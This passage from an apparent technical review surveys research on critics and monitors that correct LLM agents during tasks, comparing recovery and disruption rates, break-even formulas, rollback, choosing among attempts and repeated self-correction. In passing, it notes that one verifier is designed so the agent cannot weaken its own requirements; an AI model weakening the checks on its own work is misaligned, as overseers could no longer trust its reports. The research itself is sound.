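Most of the gain in safety came from the block itself, since even the generic version raised the share of correct values by 16 points. But the generic block also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, and naming the parameter in the message removed nearly all of that loss. After a generic block, the agent often kept guessing and sometimes changed values that had been right. The specific message was therefore worth including here, although its 1.8-point advantage in completed tasks is no larger than the margin of error on either completion rate.

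Even with the specific message, the agent failed to recover in 63% of the runs in which the critic blocked it. In one of these failures, the user asked for a meeting with Sarah, and the agent invented the date, time and duration. The critic blocked the attempt and named all three invented details. The agent then asked the user about the day and time but guessed the duration again. After a second block, it told the user that it was having trouble with the calendar system. The critic's message identified the problem but did not include an instruction to ask the user, and the experiment did not test a message with one.

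### A warning learned from past failures

The Latent Critic needs access to the model's internal activity. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a checker that needs only records of earlier runs, described in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*. They collected these trajectories from ALFWorld and three other text environments: TextWorld (games), ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) and TravelPlanner (trip planning). A language model and a set of rules then sorted each action into one of six classes: no error, illegal, repeated, wrong target, done before a precondition was met, or unnecessary when a useful action was available.

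The checker stores these runs as a graph, in which each distinct action and each trajectory is a node. Each trajectory is linked to its actions. Actions that followed one another are also linked, and each of these links stores a numerical summary of what the agent observed between the two actions. A graph neural network, which represents each node partly through its neighbors, learns to predict the class of a trajectory's latest action.

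When the agent proposes an action, the system adds it to the graph as part of the current trajectory. If the network predicts an error with enough confidence, the agent has to choose again, with up to three attempts per step. It receives the type of error, a definition, three examples of similar failures and an instruction not to repeat the action. It does not receive a replacement action, because Zheng and colleagues wanted the agent to rely on its own reasoning.

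Across the four environments and three agent models, the average share of tasks passed rose from 55.8% to 65.6%. This 9.8-point gain is smaller than the 14.69% in the paper's abstract. More than a third of it comes from Gemma3 on TravelPlanner, where the pass rate rose from 55% to 97%. A TravelPlanner run passes if the agent delivers a final plan, and the four other feedback methods also raised Gemma3's pass rate there above 92%. Most of that jump therefore seems to come from making the agent try again, regardless of which detector is used.

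The other methods used the same three-attempt loop with a different detector, such as a search for similar past runs or GPT-4o as a judge. Their average gains were between 2.5 and 5.5 points, which suggests that better detection added several points. However, the advantage is uncertain in any one environment. In five repeats of the TextWorld test, Gemma3 rose from 70.5% to 76.0% with the checker, and Qwen2.5 fell from 65.0% to 64.0%. Without the checker, scores typically varied by about six points between runs.

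The detector classified 92.75% of actions correctly for GPT-4o mini in TravelPlanner, but 92.7% of all the actions contained no error, so always answering "no error" would have scored about the same. In ALFWorld with the same model, its accuracy was 64.0%, ten percentage points higher than always choosing the most common class would have achieved.

There is little sign that the extra detail in the critique helped. Leaving out the definitions lowered the TextWorld score of each of the two models tested by 2.5 points, or one task out of 40. Leaving out the examples lowered Qwen2.5's score from 65% to 50% in TextWorld but raised it from 82.6% to 87.5% in ScienceWorld. All these versions still named the type of error, so the tests do not show whether a plain rejection would have worked as well.

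### A critic in a copy of the environment

Both of these checkers judge a proposed action without looking at the environment themselves. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave a critic a copy of the environment, restored to the step under review. The critic may look up anything in the copy but not change it. If it finds a problem, it sends the agent an explanation and a corrected next step. Otherwise, it sends nothing. In the ticket case, such a critic could fetch the reservation again and check the insurance before the agent continued.

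The experiment had four sources of help: the critic, the agent's model reflecting on its progress, a stronger model that dictated the next action, and an adviser that compared the trajectory with a note of the agent's mistakes on other tasks. The adviser was the agent's own model with a different prompt. It sent the agent a diagnosis, a next action, up to two further actions, and the note itself as a reminder.

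Li and colleagues tested these messages in ALFWorld, the online store WebShop, and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They took 1,864 recorded trajectories, inserted each kind of message after every step except the last, and let the agent finish each time. With $S$ for the task score, $\tau$ for the original trajectory and $\tau^{m,t}$ for the run with message $m$ after step $t$, the effect of a message is

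$$\Delta_m(\tau,t) = S(\tau^{m,t}) - S(\tau).$$

The researchers used these roughly 82,000 reruns to train a monitor that determines when to call for help. The monitor uses 14 measures of the model's uncertainty, such as how evenly it spread its probability over possible next words, to predict $\Delta$ for each step. It picks the step with the highest prediction and sends a message only if that prediction passes a threshold. Because a message can only lower the score of a run that would have succeeded, the researchers set the threshold to limit how many such runs the monitor disturbs.

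The monitor can work during the attempt, or wait until the end and roll the environment back to the chosen step. When the help came from the adviser, the monitor raised scores in all 12 combinations of environment, agent model and timing, by 7.8 points on average. Waiting was better than helping during the attempt mainly in ALFWorld, where the agent model Qwen3.6-35B's score rose from 52.5% to 71.1% with help during the attempt and to 78.4% with a rollback. In AppWorld, the two timings performed almost equally.

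Part of the rollback's benefit came from running the task again. To measure this, the researchers also returned the agent to the same steps without any message. With Gemma-4-31B as the agent in ALFWorld, the full gain was 10.7 points, and 5.0 of those came from the message. In AppWorld, Gemma's gain came entirely from the message, since rollback alone slightly lowered the score.

With Gemma, the critic helped less than the adviser in every setting, even though the critic could inspect the environment. The table shows the gains in points when a monitor, trained separately for each source of help, chose when to use it.

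| Source of help | AppWorld, after / during | ALFWorld, after / during | WebShop, after / during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with a note of past mistakes | 4.5 / 4.6 | 10.7 / 8.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| Critic in a copy of the environment | 2.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 4.2 |
| Stronger model dictating the next action | 1.9 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 3.7 |
| The agent's own reflection | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 0.2 |

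The critic, the stronger model and the adviser all supplied a ready-made next step, so supplying one was not enough to make a critique effective. The adviser may have helped more because its advice reflected how this agent tends to fail, or because that advice stayed with the agent for the rest of the task. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the messages differed in several ways at once. Letting the monitor choose the source of help at each step did not improve on always using the adviser.

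The best time to help often differed from the time of the mistake. In the AppWorld runs that help could rescue, messages helped most in the middle of the trajectory, while a judge model usually placed the first error in the last third. Messages also brought smaller gains after steps the judge had marked as wrong than after steps it had marked as correct. With a rollback, a monitor trained to find wrong steps raised Gemma's score from 69.0% to 71.6%, while the monitor trained on the measured effects of help raised it to 73.4%.

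## When a correction rescues a task and when it disrupts one

Like Li and colleagues' monitor, every critic has to balance rescuing runs that would have failed against disturbing runs that would have succeeded. Whether it raises or lowers the overall score depends on how often the agent fails without it and how the agent reacts to correction.

### The break-even failure rate

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, put the trade-off into a formula. Suppose an agent attempts the same tasks with and without a critic, and fails a share $p$ of them without one. The *recovery rate* $r$ is the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes. The *disruption rate* $d$ is the share of the unaided successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is then

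$$\Delta = p \cdot r - (1-p) \cdot d.$$

This is positive when $p \cdot r > d - p \cdot d$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

If the recovery and disruption rates are equal, the critic helps only an agent that fails more than half the time. The less often an agent fails, the lower the disruption rate must be for the critic to help. At a failure rate of 20%, roughly that of the leading models on the older τ-bench tasks, each percentage point of disruption cancels four points of recovery.

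In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Vasudev and colleagues measured a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%. The threshold is therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the tasks unaided, which is above the threshold, so the formula gives a gain of about 4.7 percentage points.

The formula necessarily matches the pilot's results because $p \cdot r$ is the fraction of all tasks that were recovered, $(1-p) \cdot d$ is the fraction that were disrupted, and the formula only restates the difference between them. To test the formula, we need to check whether the pilot's rates predict the results on a larger set of tasks.

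For ALFWorld, the pilot correctly predicted that the critic would help but overestimated how much. In the full run, the agent failed 94% of 202 tasks unaided. At the pilot's rates, the critic should have added about 8 points, but its four versions added between 1.1 and 2.8. The pilot's disruption rate was based on very few cases, because the agent solved only 10.7% of 50 tasks, or about five per pass.

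### An accurate critic that lowered scores

The critic in these experiments was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model that Vasudev and colleagues trained to predict failure. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs on HotPotQA and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing and other tools. They labeled each step with the final outcome of its run.

On tasks held out from training, the critic's AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it gave a step from a failed run a higher failure score than a step from a successful run 94% of the time.

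When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The system could intervene up to three times per task, and the agent had 15 steps. The researchers ran both versions with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, which they rescaled to match observed failure rates more closely.

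| Success rate (%) | No critic | Undo, raw / calibrated | Warn, raw / calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 / 54.7 | 51.3 / 49.7 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 / 68.7 | 67.3 / 66.7 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 / 38.0 | 34.7 / 36.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 / 12.2 | 8.9 / 10.0 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 / 27.8 | 23.3 / 31.1 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 / 16.7 | 12.2 / 14.4 |
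| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 / 6.9 | 8.6 / 7.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 / 15.0 | 15.3 / 13.4 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 / 15.8 | 15.3 / 16.5 |

No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The best result was a 2.8-point gain for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld (p = 0.014), though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more on that benchmark.

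GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 reacted differently to a critic that interrupted them at similar rates. With raw probabilities, the critic intervened 2.5 times per task with GLM-4.7 and 2.8 times with MiniMax-M2.1. Undoing actions at that rate left GLM-4.7's HotPotQA score unchanged but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's by 26 points, a gap that the slightly higher intervention rate alone does not explain. Under intervention, MiniMax-M2.1 ended 46.1% of its HotPotQA runs without an answer, compared with 3.3% when it worked alone.

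### Right answers that the critic overturned

Almost all the disruption occurred at the start of a run. In every disrupted run that Vasudev and colleagues examined, the agent had succeeded within two steps when it worked without the critic. For example, one HotPotQA question asks which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in the film *Scream 2*. The agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf, but the critic objected, so the agent began to search. The critic objected to the search as well, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

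The same pressure sometimes helped. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, the agent first guessed Carter. After three interventions, it looked the question up and correctly answered Seals.

One pass of Qwen-3-8B through 100 HotPotQA questions shows how the two effects add up. The agent answered 58 correctly by itself. With the critic it lost 11 of those and gained 7 others. That makes $r$ 7/42, or 17%, and $d$ 11/58, or 19%, so the break-even failure rate is 53%. The agent's actual failure rate was 42%. (The paper also pools recoveries and disruptions over HotPotQA and GAIA, but those totals do not fit the success rates. For GLM-4.7 they list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a large gain.)

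In the same pass, 78 of the 100 questions had three or more interventions. The agent failed only 42 questions unaided, so at least 36 of the 78 were questions it could answer correctly without help. The critic's high AUROC did not prevent this, because AUROC measures how well the critic ranks steps, regardless of the threshold for intervening. Interventions also led to further interventions, as in the *Scream 2* case. The experiment shows that a critic with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, but it does not show how a critic with few false alarms would affect the agent.

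The researchers then replaced the critic with cruder triggers, using the version that undoes actions, on Qwen-3-8B and HotPotQA.

| When the system undid an action | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0 |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7 |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3 |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0 |
| When the critic's prediction passed 60% | 51.0 |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0 |
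| When the critic's prediction passed 70% | 54.0 |

The critic at its usual threshold did barely better than random timing, and a simple rule against early intervention did about as well as the critic at its best threshold. These gaps are small, and the same settings scored 54.7% in the main experiment but 51.0% here, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence.

Delaying interventions does not help on every task, however. On ALFWorld, restricting them to later steps removed the gain. Qwen-3-8B scored 4.3% with late undoing and 5.8% with late warnings, compared with 5.8% with no critic. A household chore takes many steps, so there is no correct first answer for an early intervention to disrupt, and an agent that goes wrong needs time to recover.

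### How much a better critic could gain

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what a critic with perfect foresight would achieve on HotPotQA if it undid actions only in runs that were going to fail. They compared this with running the agent twice and keeping the better result.

| Gain over no critic on HotPotQA, in points | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect intervention | 7.7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
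| Perfect choice between two runs | 11.0 | 6.7 | 11.0 |

They conclude that intervention can bring only small gains, and that developers should prefer choosing among finished attempts whenever $d$ is greater than $r$. But a perfect critic in this sense only brings $d$ to zero, which leaves $p \cdot r$, and $r$ still reflects a correction that doesn't identify what went wrong. A more informative correction could raise $r$. The rule about $d$ and $r$ is also too strict, because in the ALFWorld pilot $d$ was more than four times $r$ and the critic still helped.

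Another limit is that the critic was tiny. A version with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better, but both learned from the same few tasks. The critic's held-out test covered only 21 tasks. Fuller warnings written by the agent's own model helped Qwen-3-8B but hurt MiniMax-M2.1 further, so richer critiques are not necessarily safer. GAIA had just 30 tasks, too few to detect changes smaller than about 12 points, so the smaller losses of the other two agents are uncertain, though MiniMax-M2.1's collapse is beyond doubt.

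A much stronger critic produced very different rates. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent submits claims about its work as it goes. A group of model-based checkers tests the claims, running programs or inspecting files where needed, and returns any counterexample. One checker writes the requirements for the finished task without seeing the agent's account of it, so the agent cannot weaken them. If the agent tries to stop before its final claim has passed, the system sends it back to work, up to three times.

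On 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the agent solved 63 alone and 73 with the checkers. With them, it solved 16 of the 24 tasks it had failed alone, a recovery rate of 67%, and failed 6 of the 63 it had solved, a disruption rate of 10%. The break-even failure rate is therefore 12%, well below the agent's 28%. GLM-4.7 failed HotPotQA questions about as often, but Vasudev and colleagues' critic did not improve its results.

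The agent also solved 11 of 12 research-level maths problems, up from 8. On one of them, its first answer was off by about one part in $10^{15}$, too little for a numerical check to reveal. The checkers refuted it with algebra, and the agent corrected it. Each agent ran only once per task, so chance accounts for some of the gains and losses. The checking also made the runs about ten times slower.

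### Errors that agents fix by themselves

A critic may correctly identify an error and still have no reason to intervene, because the agent may be about to fix it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 recorded runs by agents that browsed websites, edited documents and worked across desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The resulting dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents fixed without outside help.

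Agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9%. In 172 cases, the agent got past the error without showing any sign of noticing it. For instance, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product.

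In the 727 runs that contained errors and had a recorded result, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they fixed every error, 18.0% when they fixed some, and 20.6% when they fixed none. The partly fixed runs were probably harder from the start, since each must have contained at least two errors, so their low completion rate does not mean that fixing some errors is useless. The 20.6% rate also shows that agents can sometimes complete a task without fixing their errors.

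Agents that had already recovered from one error fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the first recovery taught the agent something. Alternatively, some types of error may be easy to fix, in which case an agent that fixed one error would probably have fixed another of the same type anyway.

These results support delaying a correction only when the mistake can still be undone. An agent that types a city into the wrong field can fix it two steps later, but the agent in the airline case may have cancelled the ticket by then.

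To tell the two kinds of error apart, Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, which predicts at the moment of an error whether the agent will fix it. It sees the goal and up to five steps, including screenshots, ending with the error. Several small classifiers, trained on past errors, each give a score $s_j$ for how likely the error is to remain. A language model separately gives a verdict $v$, which is 1 if it expects the error to remain and −1 if it expects a recovery. Leaving out some rescaling, ReCoF combines them as

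$$P(\text{not fixed}) = \sigma\Big(b_v + b_m + \sum_j (w_j + v\,u_j)\, s_j\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, $b_v$ depends on the verdict and $b_m$ on which model the agent uses. The weights $w_j$ and $u_j$ come from training. Because $v$ appears inside the sum, the verdict changes how much ReCoF trusts each classifier.

On 238 new errors from desktop tasks, ReCoF's average F1 over the two outcomes was 73% to 74% for each of the three agents. The language model alone scored 69%, 73% and 62%. ReCoF still missed 25% to 41% of the errors that the agents never fixed.

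A live critic would do worse than ReCoF, because ReCoF is given the step where the error occurred and a critic would first have to find it. Duan and colleagues also ran no interventions. Their predictor estimates whether an agent needs help but not whether help would work, and an agent that cannot fix an error alone may not be able to fix it with a hint either.

### Testing help from the same starting point

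Researchers can test whether an intervention helps by copying a run at one moment and continuing it twice, once with the intervention and once without. Comparing separate runs is less reliable because an agent may succeed in one and fail in another by chance.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an intervention in ALFWorld using Qwen3-14B with random sampling turned off. A quarter of the way through a task, they sometimes replaced the agent's current observation with the one from two actions earlier. The intervention was an extra "look" command that showed the agent its current surroundings.

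On 106 tasks, when the agent had received an outdated observation, the immediate look rescued 17 runs and disrupted 10. When nothing was wrong, it rescued 2 and disrupted 6, so even a truthful reminder could disrupt an agent. The pattern was weaker on a second set of 100 tasks, where the look gained 4 points after an outdated observation and made no net difference otherwise.

The agent did not always need to see what the look command returned. In a further test, the researchers ran the command but hid its result, which still rescued eight of the ten runs that the full version had rescued. It is unclear why this helped.

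Xiao and colleagues then trained a router to decide when to look. It estimates the chance that the agent has received a faulty observation and the chances of success with and without a look. It triggers a look only if an error is likely, failure is a real risk, and the look is more likely to rescue the task than to harm it, with harm counted double. They tested the router on 75 new tasks under four conditions: a correct observation, one that was one step out of date, one that was two steps out of date, and a missing observation.

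Over these 300 runs, the success rate rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 rescues and 2 disruptions. The recovery rate was 12%, the same as in Vasudev and colleagues' pilot on ALFWorld, but the disruption rate was 1% instead of 56%, which lowers the break-even failure rate from 82% to 7%. The router never interrupted a run with a correct observation. Predicting the benefit of a look may not have been necessary, however. A simpler trigger that only detected faulty observations, tuned to act about as often, rescued six runs and disrupted none. The difference between it and the router was within the margin of error.

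The failure rate depends heavily on the set-up. Xiao and colleagues' agent solved 81% of its ALFWorld tasks with correct observations and up to 64 actions. The agents in *The Intervention Paradox* solved between 6% and 16% with 15 steps. A team that switched on a critic because it had seen ALFWorld described as a high-failure benchmark could easily be wrong about how often its own agent fails.

In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on more varied tasks, using mistakes that the agents made naturally. Sentry checks an agent's last five steps for signs of trouble, such as loops or claims that the observations do not support. It then sends the agent a diagnosis with advice drawn from earlier recoveries. The researchers copied 200 runs at points where Sentry was due to intervene and continued each one with and without its help. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the runs with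 help and 33.5% of those without. The final score was better with help in 74 pairs, equal in 101 and worse in 25.

Sentry's own checker judged whether a problem had passed. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 82% of cases, but the final scores did not depend on them. These figures cover only moments that Sentry had selected. When Ji and colleagues removed the check on whether help was needed, the average reward on WebShop fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 that the agent earned alone.

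### Choosing among finished attempts

The alternative that Vasudev and colleagues recommend leaves the agent alone while it works. The agent attempts the task several times, and the critic picks which result to use. With two attempts, the choice matters only for the share $c$ of tasks in which exactly one attempt succeeds. A single attempt would succeed on half of those on average. If the critic picks the successful attempt with probability $a$, then

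$$\Delta = c\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

On these tasks, any critic that does better than chance raises the score, whatever the failure rate, but a mid-task critic can do far better than chance and still lower it.

A critic can be accurate on average over many tasks and still choose badly between attempts at the same task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers to one question, with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74. The same judge may still look accurate over a whole dataset if it can tell easy questions from hard ones. The critic in *The Intervention Paradox* may have had this problem, since its AUROC compared steps from different tasks. When Vasudev and colleagues used its scores to choose between a successful and a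 failed run of the same task, the scores picked the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B, though these samples are too small to be conclusive.

Real critics achieve only part of the gain that would come from always choosing the best attempt. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of attempts on a 20-level scale. They averaged all the levels, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of taking the most likely one. This avoids ties, which a conventional judge produced in 27% of comparisons.

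| Kwok and colleagues' results (%) | Average single attempt | Critic's choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, five attempts by one model | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs), one attempt each by three models | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

The critic achieved 38% of the possible gain in the first case and 25% in the second. On SWE-Bench Verified, the best of the three models scored 76.8% alone, so the choice added only 1.4 points over always using that model.

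Extra attempts can even lower the success rate when a weak judge chooses among them. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models judge agents' runs, a single attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time across 14 tasks. The success rate was slightly lower when GPT-5.2 chose among ten attempts. Failed attempts far outnumbered successful ones, and some of the failures looked convincing.

Running checks also helps a critic choose among several attempts at a task. Sun and colleagues gave their checkers five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The checkers ranked a successful attempt first on 80 tasks, compared with 74 for Kwok and colleagues' method using the same underlying model. Perfect choices would have scored 86. The 80 is somewhat generous because it includes tasks where successful and failed attempts tied for first. In two of the six avoidable misses, the checkers read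 a requirement too literally and rejected the only attempt that had passed.

Whether an agent should choose among several candidates or correct one depends on how good the correction is. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, trained a critic to label each proposed step as critical, exploratory or unproductive. In their method, EditAct, the critic replaces each unproductive step, and the reasoning behind it, with its own version before the agent acts. They compared EditAct with choosing the best of three proposed steps each time and with choosing the best of three complete attempts.

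| Average over six benchmarks (%) | Agent alone | Best of three steps | Best of three attempts | EditAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.5 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42.2 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 48.8 |

EditAct beat both alternatives on every benchmark. Replacing the step mattered most. On three of the benchmarks, the largest agent gained 0.4 to 2.2 points when the critic sent a hint instead of a new step, and 6.1 to 11.2 points with the full method. An interruption also does less damage when it comes with a good next step. Replacing steps at random moments still gained 1.1 to 3.7 points, whereas undoing steps at random had lowered Qwen-3-8B's score on HotPotQA by 8 points or more.

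The comparison gives EditAct two advantages. Its critic had extensive training on the same kinds of task, which the model that chose among attempts lacked. The critic was also built on the largest of the three agents, so when it corrected the two smaller ones, a stronger model was in effect taking over some of their steps. With a more capable agent, Qwen3.5-Plus, EditAct still raised the score on a web-search benchmark from 44.1% to 52.7%, but its gains on command-line and software tasks were limited.

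Choosing among complete attempts, like retrying after a failure, works only if the agent can repeat the task without consequences. A coding agent can write three patches and submit one, but an airline's agent has only one conversation with each customer.

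## What happens when the loop runs many times

Over a long task, a critic has many chances to fix errors and even more to cause them, so low rates of recovery and disruption can add up to large effects.

### Errors over a long task

Suppose that an agent gets 2% of its steps wrong, that the steps are independent, and that one uncorrected error ruins the task. The chance of completing 50 steps is then $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. A critic that repairs half the errors cuts the error rate to 1% and raises the chance of success to about 61%. If the same critic also spoils 1% of the correct steps, the gain vanishes. With $e$ for the error rate, and with $r$ and $d$ now counting steps instead of whole tasks, the chance of completing $n$ steps is

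$$\big[(1-e)(1-d) + e\,r\big]^n.$$

In this case, the chance that all 50 steps are correct is $0.9802^{50}$, or about 37%. The agent takes 49 correct steps for every wrong one, so spoiling 1% of the correct steps nearly cancels the gain from repairing half of the wrong ones.

Real agents can do better or worse than the independence assumption predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), an agent calls other programs to complete chains of subtasks, where later subtasks depend on earlier results. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them separately. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which covers only the final subtask and the earlier results that matter for later ones. The rest may come from the agent's skill. Agents also repair some errors before those errors do damage, including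 about half of the errors that Duan and colleagues recorded.

A model that sees its own earlier mistakes in the conversation tends to make more, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. From a manual reading of failed runs, the paper estimates that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are loose because whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

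*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that how often an agent makes errors matters less than whether it can see the first one and recover from it. On that view, a critic that finds the first error early is more useful than one that slightly lowers the error rate everywhere. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over many steps. The 50-step calculation is therefore a poor forecast for any real agent, but it shows how little disruption it takes to cancel the benefit of a critic.

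### Revising the same answer

Repetition works differently when the agent revises one answer again and again, because a later round can undo the damage of an earlier one. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct before a round of revision. Afterwards the share is

$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)\,r.$$

The first term counts correct answers that survive the round, and the second counts wrong answers that the round fixes. Accuracy stops changing when $a' = a$, which gives

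$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+d}.$$

Subtracting $a^*$ from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance to this limit by $1-r-d$. After $t$ rounds,

$$a_t = a^* + (1-r-d)^t\,(a_0 - a^*).$$

With a recovery rate of 10% and a disruption rate of 5%, the limit is 67% and each round closes 15% of the remaining distance.

| Rounds of revision | Accuracy from an 80% start | Accuracy from a 40% start |
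|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 78.0% | 44.0% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 47.4% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 69.3% | 61.4% |
| No limit | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The stronger starting point loses accuracy even though the loop is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. It starts above the limit, and a round helps only while accuracy is below the limit. This is the same break-even condition that applies to a single correction.

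Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equations. They measured the two rates in one round of self-correction and used them to predict the results of five rounds. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones in tests covering eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight sets of questions, though not every combination.

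In a further test, Yang and colleagues set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100% by choosing which first answers it received. Its accuracy moved towards the same limit each time. They also simulated a perfect checker, which never lets the model change a correct answer. The disruption rate is then zero, and the formula becomes

$$a_t = 1-(1-r)^t(1-a_0),$$

which approaches 100%.

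The wording of the prompt alone could change the limit. When Llama3-8B was prompted with "Are you sure?" about its school maths answers, it replaced more of its correct answers. The limit dropped below the starting accuracy, so accuracy fell towards it. Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because the limits they measured without outside feedback were not very high.

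The theory assumes that the model sees only its latest answer, whereas Self-Refine keeps every draft and critique in the prompt. It also assumes that the two rates stay constant across rounds, which held fairly well for Llama3-8B but may not hold elsewhere. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repair their own programs and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. In that case, the loop fixes the easy failures first, the recovery rate drops because mostly hard ones remain, and accuracy levels off earlier than the formula predicts. Even a perfect checker can't bring the score to 100% if the model never finds the answer to some questions.

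### What the rates look like in practice

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, call the recovery rate the error correction rate (ECR) and the disruption rate the error introduction rate (EIR). Their rule is the same break-even condition, which allows another round of revision only while accuracy is below $r/(r+d)$.

In tests of seven models on two sets of maths problems and one set of multi-step yes-or-no reasoning questions, self-correction avoided a loss of accuracy only in models with a disruption rate (EIR) below 0.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy, so greater general ability did not guarantee a low disruption rate.

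The 0.5% boundary probably does not apply to models other than these, because the tolerable EIR depends on accuracy. At 95% accuracy, even with an EIR of 0.5%, the loop must fix 9.5% of the wrong answers to break even.

Liu and Meng also lowered the disruption rate (EIR) by prompting the model to verify its answer first. GPT-4o mini's EIR fell from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. At a rate of 2%, the model can lose at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The tiny gain shows that the prompt prevented harm without making the model much better at fixing errors. Models that already had a very low EIR hardly changed.

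A developer can't work out these rates from overall accuracy before and after a revision. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) illustrates this with the experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had 191 of 200 maths problems right before its first review and 183 afterwards. The model may have spoiled eight answers and fixed none, or spoiled 17 and fixed all nine of its errors. Over many reviews, accuracy would approach 0% in the first case and 92% in the second. To tell which case is closer, a developer needs a record of whether each answer was right before and after the review.

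The rates also depend on the model's input during revision. Reitich had two small open models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again given each other's solutions.

| Model that answers again | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, reading Mistral's solution | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8% → 67.4% |
| Mistral, reading Llama 3.2's solution | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6% → 85.2% |

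In a programming test, Reitich gave a model 357 working programs to revise. It broke 28 of them when it worked from the program alone and 100 when it also received material that another model wrote to help. A loop that adds new advice in each round may therefore have a disruption rate that changes from round to round, so the rate measured in the first round may not predict the rate in the fifth.

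### Mistaking stagnation for progress

In the cases covered so far, the right answers were known. An agent that works for weeks on an open-ended goal has no such answers to check against, and it may judge its own progress. Park and Choi (2026) tested this situation in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*

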